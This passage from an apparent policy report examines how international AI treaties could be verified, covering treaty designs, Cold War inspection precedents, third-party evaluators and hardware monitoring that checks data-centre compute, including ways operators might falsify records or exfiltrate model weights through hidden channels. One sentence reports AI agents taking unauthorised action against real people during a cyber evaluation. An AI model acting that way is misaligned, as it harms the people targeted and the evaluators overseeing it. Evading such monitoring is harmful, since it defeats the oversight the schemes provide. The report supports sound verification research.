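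If the regulator did nothing, the American president would have to judge how strong the evidence was and then negotiate, threaten or let the matter drop. Plan A could establish the facts faster than MIRI's procedure, especially if its devices worked as planned, but it would give the president less guidance on how to respond.

### Objections to Plan A's institutions

Supporters describe Plan A as "trustless", but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two governments would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. The governments would also have to agree on standards of evidence and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

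Mutual auditing answers some of this objection. The United States would not need to trust Chinese inspectors, because it would send its own, and it could compare China's declarations with sales records. But auditors cannot settle how much evidence justifies an accusation. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint yet published, but argues that its weakest point is people's conduct rather than technology, because officials could receive clear evidence and still explain it away.

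The lack of a procedure for settling disputes is a more serious gap. One online reviewer argued that two governments about to put their economies at each other's mercy would want to know how they would settle a disagreement before either started destroying data centres. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect a missile launch, whereas the alarm about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagreed. The reviewer also doubted that the gap would be easy to fill, since two countries have no tie-breaker and neither would want other countries to outvote it.

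One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The author argued that even the loose version would be a significant improvement on the status quo.

That may be true once governments have signed, but the reviewer argued that they might refuse to sign without clearer rules. Written rules can also fail. The reviewer cited the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as a good procedure, but its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. MIRI's draft has deadlines and a council, yet it would stall at much the same point as Plan A if the United States or China refused to accept a finding against itself.

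Friedman also doubts that both governments would want the bargain. Plan A would give Chinese companies time to catch up and access to American methods, which might persuade China to sign but might also lead the United States to refuse.

The authors' individual estimates of the chance that Plan A happens range from 3% to 15%. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years, equivalent to about 6% a year.

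### Designs built around an agency

Other proposals give more of the work to an international body. After the Alva Myrdal Centre's event, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommended an organisation that would combine continuous monitoring of computing power, visits as a backup and governments' own satellites. If it followed the chemical weapons inspectorate's practice, its staff would see the raw data, while its members would mostly see conclusions. That would protect company secrets better than MIRI's draft, but the US and Chinese governments would have to trust the staff.

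*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining national regulation with three international arrangements. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and an International AI Agency would check whether each country's rules met a common standard. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop members from exporting advanced chips to countries without the agency's approval. A country that broke the rules could lose that approval and, as a result, its supply of chips. The third arrangement would be a partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States.

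Belfield argues that chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods do. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The threat would work well against a country that imports all its chips. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and weaker still against the United States, which controls much of the supply. The United States would also have to decide whether to sell its best chips to China if the agency approved China's rules. If it refused, China would gain little by seeking approval.

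A third approach relies on AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a treaty that would allow developers to train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. An international network of institutes would supervise audits of the models and of the developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

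Governments would give up less at the start under this treaty, because training stops only if the institutes find a reason to stop it. The treaty therefore depends heavily on their judgment. CAISI has no power over companies and China has no clear counterpart to it, so both countries would need new laws before a pause would have much effect. An institute might also hesitate to halt training at its own country's leading company while a foreign competitor continued.

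### Judging a site or judging a country

An agency would have to decide how far to look beyond what states declare. The IAEA once concentrated on declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole, combining inspection results with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. Its analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and concentrate on the most plausible ones.

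For AI, the routes would include misusing a declared data centre, diverting chips to a secret one, and renting computing power abroad. Looking at all of them helps because several weak signs can add up. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, then notices an odd rise in power use, which is twice as likely if the country is cheating. That alone raises the chance to only about 10%. If the agency also finds missing chips (three times as likely if the country is cheating) and learns that engineers have quietly left their jobs (twice as likely), the chance rises to 39%, assuming the signs are independent.

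The method has a political drawback, however, because the agency could order an inspection of one country and not another on identical evidence. If it had started with a 1% suspicion of a friendlier country, the same three signs would have raised that suspicion to only 11%. Russia and some other IAEA members raised a similar objection in the early 2010s, warning that the agency might treat states differently for political reasons or rely on intelligence from those states' rivals.

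An AI agency could reduce this problem by publishing the signs that trigger an inspection and applying them to every country, but the method would be less effective because cheaters would know which signs to avoid. MIRI's draft avoids this choice by letting the United States and China each form their own view of the other. This protects the CTB from accusations of bias, but leaves other members with no independent judgement to rely on.

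### What other countries would get

| Design | What another country would gain | What say it would have |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's coalition | Easier access to chips, and permission to keep using existing AI | It could propose changes, which the council could ignore |
| Plan A | Access to AI models and published research, data centres on its territory and a share of the profits | Close to none |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | The right to import advanced chips once the agency approved its rules | It would write and enforce its own rules within a common standard |
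| Conditional treaty | A part in overseeing the most dangerous models | A voice through its own institute, if it had one |

MIRI's draft would bind smaller countries more tightly than the two that would run it, the United States and China. If a suspicious data centre were in Brazil, for example, those two could approve a challenge inspection over Brazil's objections, though Brazil could reject particular inspectors. Countries outside the coalition would have trouble buying chips and could face sanctions, or even an attack if they tried to build superintelligence. The council could admit more members only if the United States and China both agreed.

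Plan A offers more, although Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and considers their participation helpful but not strictly necessary. Its promise to share research is valuable because companies in many countries could catch up with the leaders. Its promise to share money is much less generous. According to Hamamoto, American adults in the scenario receive $45,000 each in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive averages of $1,200 and $9,000. Plan A calls this a concession to political reality. Governments outside the United States might find the difference hard to defend at home.

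Several of these countries could bargain for a larger role. Friedman names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among those with interests and leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under MIRI's draft, it could not ship one to another member without the consent of both the United States and China, and the Netherlands would have no seat on the council at first. The Dutch government signed the Finland-Norway call for an international institution, but it would probably ask for a larger role before agreeing to MIRI's draft.

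Taiwan is harder to include, because China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could put inspectors in the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, but Taiwan would have to open its most valuable industry to a body in which Beijing had a veto.

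## Neutral states, national institutes and private evaluators as verifiers

Governments that won't admit a rival's inspectors and can't wait for a new agency could use third-party verification, in which a neutral country, another government's AI institute or a private firm checks compliance. The verifier must be independent of both sides, know what to look for, have access to the right places and be acceptable to both governments. Two Cold War attempts to use neutral outsiders ran into trouble mainly over access.

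### Two neutrals from each side in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from building up their forces in Korea. They could bring in soldiers only to replace departing ones, and weapons only to replace lost or worn-out ones of the same type. The armistice gave the job of checking this to a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of four senior officers. The US-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its troops had not fought in the war, as Jonsson explains in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006).

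The commission had 20 inspection teams, each with equal numbers of members from the two pairs of countries. Ten teams watched ports, airfields and railway stations, five in the North and five in the South. The other ten could travel to investigate complaints.

In North Korea, inspectors had to give two hours' notice of their checks and could not see original documents. At Manpo station they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the declaration exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, found apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another. He thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of five.

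In October 1953 the United Nations Command accused the North of bringing in crated fighter aircraft. After a delay, a team inspected the airfield and saw many new combat aircraft. The North said they had been there since before the armistice but would not produce the logbooks. The four members reported nothing because they could not agree on what to report.

In 1954, according to Hansard, the British minister Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament that inspections in North Korea could be obstructed in three ways. A two-to-two vote could stop a team from setting out, the North could deny the team proper facilities when it arrived, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members could then prevent an agreed report. A fifth member with a casting vote would have solved the voting problems, but North Korean guards would still have controlled access.

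Lloyd spoke for one side, which also broke the rules. From April 1954 the United Nations Command imposed similar restrictions on inspectors in the South, and that November a South Korean general warned the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country within a week, as a delegate told the UN General Assembly. But some of the evidence against the North comes from its own allies, and it shows that choosing friendly neutrals did not make North Korea more willing to allow inspections. According to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, internal Czechoslovak reports describe false information and poor assistance from the North Koreans. In 1967 a Czech diplomat complained to a Romanian colleague that North Korea would not let even the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations investigate incidents, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from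 Pyongyang to Bucharest, No.76.134* (1967).

The weak inspections did the most harm to the side that declared more. By the end of February 1954, the United Nations Command had reported bringing in 2,434 combat aircraft, and the communist side had reported none. American officers came to believe that the armistice was holding back their forces while the North rearmed. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (Sebald, August 1955) compared three ways to end the commission's work in the South. The United Nations Command suspended the inspections in May 1956, and by mid-June every team had withdrawn. A year later it dropped the ban on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea.

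After communism fell in Europe, North Korea decided that the countries it had nominated were no longer neutral, and it expelled the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995. Negotiators had used the same two-plus-two formula for the 1973 ceasefire in Vietnam, where Canada gave up its seat after six months.

An AI treaty could easily repeat the Korean design. The United States might nominate Britain and Japan, for example, and China might nominate Pakistan and Russia. Each side would have members it trusted on the commission, but the commission could act only when the two sides already agreed.

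### A commission of scientists

In 1962 eight countries outside the two military alliances proposed a different kind of neutral verifier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were deadlocked in talks in Geneva on a nuclear test ban. The Western governments wanted an international network of detection posts and 12 to 20 compulsory inspections a year of tremors that might have been underground tests, while the latest Soviet draft allowed no inspections.

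On 16 April 1962, Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed a compromise in a joint memorandum. Countries would rely mainly on national detection posts and send the data to an international commission of "highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries", as the British delegate quoted it in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (*Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting*, 1962). The scientists would analyse the data and consult any country where something suspicious had happened.

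Paragraph 4 of the memorandum said that parties "could invite" the commission to visit the site of a doubtful event, but paragraph 5 referred to an obligation in paragraph 4. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, relied on "could invite" and concluded that a suspected country could decide whether to let anyone in. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, read the memorandum as making inspection obligatory, and wanted to ensure that no member of the commission could veto a visit. Their exchange is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962). The committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Thirteenth Meeting* (1962) shows that eight days later the British delegate was still asking whether the Soviet Union meant that a country "may" or "shall" invite inspectors.

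Each side had chosen the interpretation that suited its fears. The Soviet bloc regarded compulsory inspection as a cover for spying, while Western governments assumed that a cheater would never invite inspectors.

Inspection by invitation can be useful even when a country refuses, because the refusal is itself evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how often innocent countries refuse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a tremor was a secret nuclear test, and that a guilty country would refuse a visit 90% of the time. If innocent countries refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a test to 32%. If they refuse half the time because they fear spies, it rises only to 9%. Innocent AI companies would have plenty of reasons to refuse, so a refusal would be weak evidence under an AI treaty that relied on invitations.

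A neutral state that fears looking partisan can be easy to silence. The eight sponsors could have ended the argument by explaining what they meant, but they asked the nuclear powers to negotiate and stop interpreting. American diplomats had helped to keep them quiet. In a confidential cable that May (US State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*), the US delegation admitted that it had "carefully hedged" its comments while creating an impression of serious interest. By presenting the dispute as one about whose reading was correct, it had deterred the sponsors from giving a definitive answer.

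The memorandum did move both sides a little. In October, Burma's delegate said that Moscow now accepted a scientific commission that it might invite in, while the Western powers had moved towards national posts and fewer inspections, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962). But the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and governments never created the commission. The episode is therefore some evidence of how neutral countries can help negotiators, but not of how well their scientists would have inspected.

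### Who could check AI today

Most of the candidates for verifying agreements on AI training are organizations that test models. The table shows what each candidate's access depends on and why the other side might object to that candidate.

| Verifier | Basis of access | Who could end it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Voluntary agreements with developers | The developers, or the US government by putting pressure on them | Beijing would see a close American ally |
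| International network of AI institutes | Whatever access its members have | Developers and governments | China was not a founding member |
| Evaluators inside American companies | A US law that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed | The US government | Washington would write their terms |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Contracts with six companies | The companies | Their clients would choose and pay them |
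| Chinese regulators | Chinese law | The Chinese government | They answer to Beijing |

### Middle powers as brokers

Britain has made the most prominent offer. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, speaking at the United Nations in September, offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help draw up a single set of global standards for frontier AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called Britain the best country to lead on global AI regulation, though Microsoft has an interest in who regulates it.

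Britain has offered to broker standards and test models. It has not offered to inspect data centres in China or the United States.

AISI is competent at testing. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. AISI's first trends report drew on two years of tests in cyber security, chemistry and biology. But testing can go wrong. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

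These skills only partly match the job. Testers find out what a finished model can do, but a compute threshold limits the number of operations used to train it. A developer that broke the limit could avoid testing by keeping the model secret. To verify a training limit, AISI would need people who can count chips and check computing logs, and permission to enter the data centers.

A network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could share the work of verification. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, founded it in 2024. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices for evaluating models. Governments would struggle to compare results without such practices, because their testers might measure different things.

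China would have good reason to doubt the network's independence. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They have since jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable than the leading American models in cyber tasks. The finding may well be right, but to Beijing the assessment looks like two allies examining a competitor. A joint test of an American model by British and Chinese experts would do more to establish Britain as a broker.

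Switzerland or Singapore might be easier for China to accept as an inspector, for the same reasons that make them candidates to host an inspectorate. But they would still have the problem that Britain had in 2026.

### How Britain lost early access to American models

Early in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government voluntary access to the most advanced models before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the University of Surrey.

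Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Newsday reported that the controls ended around 1 July, but Mythos 5 became available again only to American organisations that the government had approved.

AISI then lost its early access. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although it had done so with an earlier model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic released more models. The White House had asked both companies to withhold these from foreign testers until American officials finished their own review, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official explained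 the request by saying "they're American companies".

The US government reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

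The accounts leave some doubt about who decided what. LBC reported that Mythos 5.1 was withheld at Washington's request, while Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The block was never complete, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Even so, the case is discouraging because it suggests that a third party depends heavily on the state it inspects. Britain is among Washington's closest allies, has a respected institute and wanted only to test models, yet an informal request was enough to shut it out. A less friendly country would probably have fared worse. The June rule applied to all foreigners, so it would have covered a Swiss or Singaporean inspector as much as a Chinese one. Nineteen days also passed between the September launches and the first report of the reversal, long enough for the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier to get two-thirds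 of the way to 10^26 FLOP.

Dependence on companies for access could also affect what a verifier reports. If AISI accused an American company of breaking a treaty, it might lose access to the company's next model. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but Beijing could suspect it without proof. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

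McBride's prediction assumes that access remains a favour. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees with each other and stop relying on commercial contracts. A treaty could contain such a guarantee. The United States could still turn inspectors away, but it would be breaking the agreement and might lose its own access to Chinese sites in return.

### Why an American auditor would not satisfy Beijing

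American companies may soon host more outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and he has proposed a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch a model develop, ask engineers about odd results and notice a training run that nobody mentioned, none of which is possible for someone who receives the finished model a week before its release.

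Greater access also creates greater risks. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) uses a matrix to relate access to risk. An embedded evaluator would probably see unreleased methods, so an American company might accept one from California but refuse one from Beijing or even London.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors may therefore start work before they know exactly which standards to apply.

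An audit finding that all six companies have excellent controls would reassure Americans, but it would not show China whether anyone in the United States had trained a model above the limit. The audit would not cover Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which are among the five largest owners of AI computing power but did not sign the accord, and it would not reveal a secret government cluster. If the US government approves the auditors and the companies choose and pay them, China has no say at any stage. Domestic audits help a government control its companies, but treaty verification has to convince a foreign government that may suspect the companies and their regulator of working together.

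The United States and China have already argued over inspections of financial auditors. A 2002 US law requires an American regulator to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. China kept the inspectors out for years, citing state secrets, although many Chinese companies sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two governments reached a deal in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two accounting firms.

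Chinese and American AI auditors could work under a similar arrangement, in which each government appoints its own auditors and lets the other re-examine their files. This would be less intrusive than sending a rival's inspectors into every laboratory. But China opened its audit files under the threat of losing access to American investors. To see the files of American AI companies, it would need comparable leverage or would have to offer equal access to the files of its own companies.

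### What Chinese rules allow

Chinese regulators have a firmer legal right of access than AISI has ever had. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, allow officials to inspect AI services. Companies must provide technical help and explain where their training data came from, how much they used and how their algorithms work. Because the law requires this access, a foreign government cannot end it by asking the developer to withdraw it.

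The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. Officials may have other powers to demand information, since few Chinese companies could refuse a request from the security services. Outsiders have no equivalent powers, and the measures give independent evaluators, Chinese or foreign, no continuing access while a model is in development. China can therefore inspect its companies for its own purposes, but it has no independent evaluator whose findings it could offer to Washington.

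Chinese developers' habit of publishing their models makes up for some of this. Anyone can download the weights, the internal numbers that training produced, and test the model without permission. Outsiders can also estimate the training compute with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters, called active parameters, for each token (a short piece of text). Its developer reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider can count the parameters but has to rely on the developer for the number of tokens. If the true number of tokens were twice as high, the compute would double too, and the published weights would not plainly show it. An evaluator present during training could check the reported number against the chips' records.

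The United States and China would both have to change their current practice to give one team of evaluators the same right of entry in each country. The US government would have to stop treating early access as something it can grant or withhold, and the Chinese government would have to admit outsiders long before a model is released to the public.

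## Monitoring equipment and data centres that rivals could both accept

An engineer who inspects a rival's laboratory cannot unlearn its methods. A computer is easier to trust with secrets because its operator can wipe its memory while the other side watches. Researchers have therefore designed equipment that would record what a data centre does and check the record without showing it to anyone. Inspectors would still count chips, install the equipment and supervise repairs, but they would have much less reason to read a company's code.

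### How the Oxford scheme works

A report by Harack and colleagues, from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, bases its scheme on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, even a small change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A company that has handed over a file's hash therefore cannot later swap the file unnoticed.

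The United States and China would each check the other. For a site in China, the process would be:

1. Both sides inspect the data centre's hardware, then monitor it continuously so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. Devices on the network cables calculate hashes of the data passing between groups of chips. The Americans receive the hashes, and the Chinese operator keeps the data.
3. The Americans choose a small sample of the hashes to check.
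4. The operator sends the matching data, code and model in encrypted form to a second data centre, which both sides have also inspected.
5. Computers there confirm that the data produce the same hashes, repeat the work and run American tests for banned activity.
6. Both governments learn whether the work passed, and the centre deletes the data.

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
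| Inspected state and its company | Their own data, every hash that leaves and the result | The secret parts of the verifier's tests |
| Verifier | The hashes, its own tests and the result | Models, training data, code and customers' requests |
| Country hosting the second data centre | People, equipment and encrypted traffic going in and out | The data and the tests |

The verifier keeps some tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but the inspected state might fear that a secret test was a program for copying its model. Harack and colleagues would let both sides review the main code before it ran, and let each use automated checks on whatever the other kept hidden. If those checks were inconclusive, human assessors could examine the data inside the building and report only a single yes or no. In extreme cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years to keep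 what they had learned secret.

Another version of the scheme replaces the devices on the cables with confidential computing, the privacy feature of some recent AI chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this possible today on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but thinks a large system that could protect the most sensitive work may take a few years of intense effort.

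Neither version would find a data centre that nobody had declared. The parties would still need a chip count for that.

### How much work a checking centre could repeat

Random sampling lets a small data centre check the records of a large one. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, however large the data centre is.

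Training is harder to check this way than ordinary use of a finished model. Answering one question is a small job with a clear beginning and end, while a training run uses thousands of chips working together for months. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language guide to a related design, warns that repeating part of a run could occupy the entire data centre.

Suppose a checking centre has 1,000 chips and the site it monitors has 100,000. Even if the checking centre ran the job as efficiently, it would need 100 hours to repeat one hour of training. During a 90-day run, it could check 21 hours of training. That would give it an 89% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 10% of the hours, but only a 19% chance if the operator had falsified 1%. If it checked single minutes instead, it could check almost 1,300 of them and would be nearly certain to catch the operator in either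 case. But the operator would then have to save the state of the run every minute, which would take a lot of storage.

Whether 1% matters depends on the treaty's compute threshold. One per cent of that site is 1,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would take about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but 29 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A low threshold therefore requires much more checking at each site than a high one, and checks at more sites.

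### Who would build the devices

Both governments would need good evidence about who designed, made, installed and tested the equipment, and how, because a back door could let a rival see everything the scheme is meant to hide.

AI chips are the hardest part to examine. Each contains tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect every transistor without destroying the chip. Destroying one chip proves little about another, because nobody can show that the two are identical. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the protections available from design to manufacture. They found that no single technique is sufficient and recommend using several together.

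This is a problem for confidential computing, which depends on the AI chip itself. China would have to trust security features designed by Nvidia, an American company. If Huawei added similar features to its chips, the United States would have to trust Huawei.

Separate monitoring devices are more promising than new features built into AI chips because each device has one narrow job and can use older, simpler chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could test the devices thoroughly or make them together in an older factory. They estimate that designing and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take several years to spread.

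The two sides could also avoid choosing a manufacturer by each installing its own device on the same cable. The two devices should always produce the same hashes. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of adding a third device from a neutral country, with an automatic alert to everyone if the hashes differed. Installation would need inspectors from both sides, and so would many repairs, since AI chips fail often.

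Dismantling a random sample of devices would help mainly against widespread tampering, but a spy may need only one compromised device. If one of 100 devices had a back door and the inspected state took ten apart, it would have only a 10% chance of picking that one.

Britain's experience with Huawei shows how difficult testing can be even with the manufacturer's cooperation. From 2010, specialists at a centre in England examined the company's telecoms equipment and source code, and a board led by a British intelligence official later oversaw the work. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Monitoring devices for AI could be far simpler than a telephone network, but the engineers who tested them would still need to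 confirm that the code they had examined was the code running on the devices.

### Recording traffic without a shared processor

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that does not need any processor trusted by both sides. All traffic between a data centre and the outside world would pass through the device. Each side would supply some of its processors and watch the other's through optical splitters, which divide a beam of light into two copies. A splitter contains no electronics, so it has no software to corrupt.

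The device handles traffic in four steps:

1. A machine from each side contributes to a stream of random numbers that neither can control alone.
2. The device uses these numbers to standardise the labels on the data, and releases the data on a fixed schedule. This removes most opportunities to send hidden messages.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts calculates hashes of the contents.
4. The hashes go to the verifier through a splitter, which gives the operator a copy. The operator calculates the same hashes and can see that nothing else has left the building.

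Cankaya and colleagues calculated what this would cost for a site with 100,000 chips. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of discovering that the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records.

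The biggest remaining weakness is that a model can give slightly different answers when a checker repeats the same work, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this tolerance could allow about 40 megabits of hidden data per second to leave a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, someone could copy a large model out in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would remove most of this weakness, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released some in April 2026.

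A more basic shortcoming for a limit on training is that the design records what enters and leaves a building but not what the chips inside do. It is therefore better at keeping a forbidden model inside than at preventing its training. Cankaya and colleagues are working on similar devices for the cables between chips. They also assume that guards and inspectors can rule out any other connection to the outside.

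All these results are estimates. The team has simulated part of the design in software but has not built the device. It expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

### Which people and companies each method relies on

Governments could reduce their dependence on any one manufacturer by using several methods at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. The layers differ in who has to be trustworthy.

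| Layer | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' designer and manufacturer |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | The makers of the devices and of the computers that analyse the data |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | The makers of the sensors and of the computers that analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees, who must be willing to report their own side |
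| Interviews with staff | Employees, who might lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Each government's own agencies, whose findings other countries cannot easily check |

The layers are not fully independent. Baker and colleagues expect both the intercepting devices and the sensors to need a secure cluster of computers for analysis. If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, together they would miss only about 3%. If two of them shared a faulty cluster and always failed together, the three would miss 9%. Governments that wanted the full benefit of three layers would have to pay for separate clusters, preferably from different suppliers.

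The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need little new technology. But an engineer in either country who reported a secret military project would take an enormous personal risk, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these three layers would be. They expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until research has progressed substantially.

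### Where to put the checking centre

Harack and colleagues favour putting the centre that repeats the computations in a neutral country over having one in each of the two countries. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a sealed audit room inside the inspected data centre. The verifier's computer would sit in that room, receive data only as pulses of light, and send out only a signed verdict.

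| Location | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In each country | Models and training data stay at home | The host might get at the verifier's tests and equipment |
| In a neutral state | Neither rival controls the ground outside | Both send secrets abroad, and a third government could seize the site |

In a neutral centre, nothing would normally enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The host could promise legal immunity, as the Netherlands did for the chemical weapons inspectorate, but that promise would bind only the host's police and courts. A 2018 US law lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to support the country's intelligence work. Neither the United States nor China could therefore be comfortable with a centre run by a company from the other, even in Switzerland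 or Singapore.

Sending the secrets abroad would also have to be legal. The US government could require a licence to send a model to a neutral centre, as it did for foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and China restricts exports of data that it considers important. Each government would need to write a standing exemption into its law. Otherwise, it could stop the checks by refusing a permit.

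Harack and colleagues accept that a host could always seize the building by force, despite its immunity. They suggest that each side keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if a seizure seemed likely. Apart from this risk, they think the host would gain little power from the centre. They also suggest building several centres in different countries, so that no single host could extract favours by threatening to close one.

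A centre in each country has a different weakness. The government under suspicion could lock the verifier out of the audit room during a crisis, when access matters most. The verifier would notice at once, however, and could treat the lockout as a warning.

The choice of site should depend partly on what the treaty limits. A neutral site best protects secret tests, which matter a great deal if the treaty bans dangerous capabilities. If the treaty sets a compute threshold instead, the verifier mainly needs to repeat computations and count operations, which requires few secrets. Both countries might therefore accept data centres at home, provided each could bring in its own hardware.

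### Putting computing power within a rival's reach

The location of data centres can also discourage governments from leaving a treaty. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China each put new computing capacity where the other could destroy it if the deal collapsed, so neither could break the agreement and keep its newest chips. *5 Plan A scenarios* describes this as concentrating chips in particular countries outside the deal, under military watch, and questions whether it is plausible.

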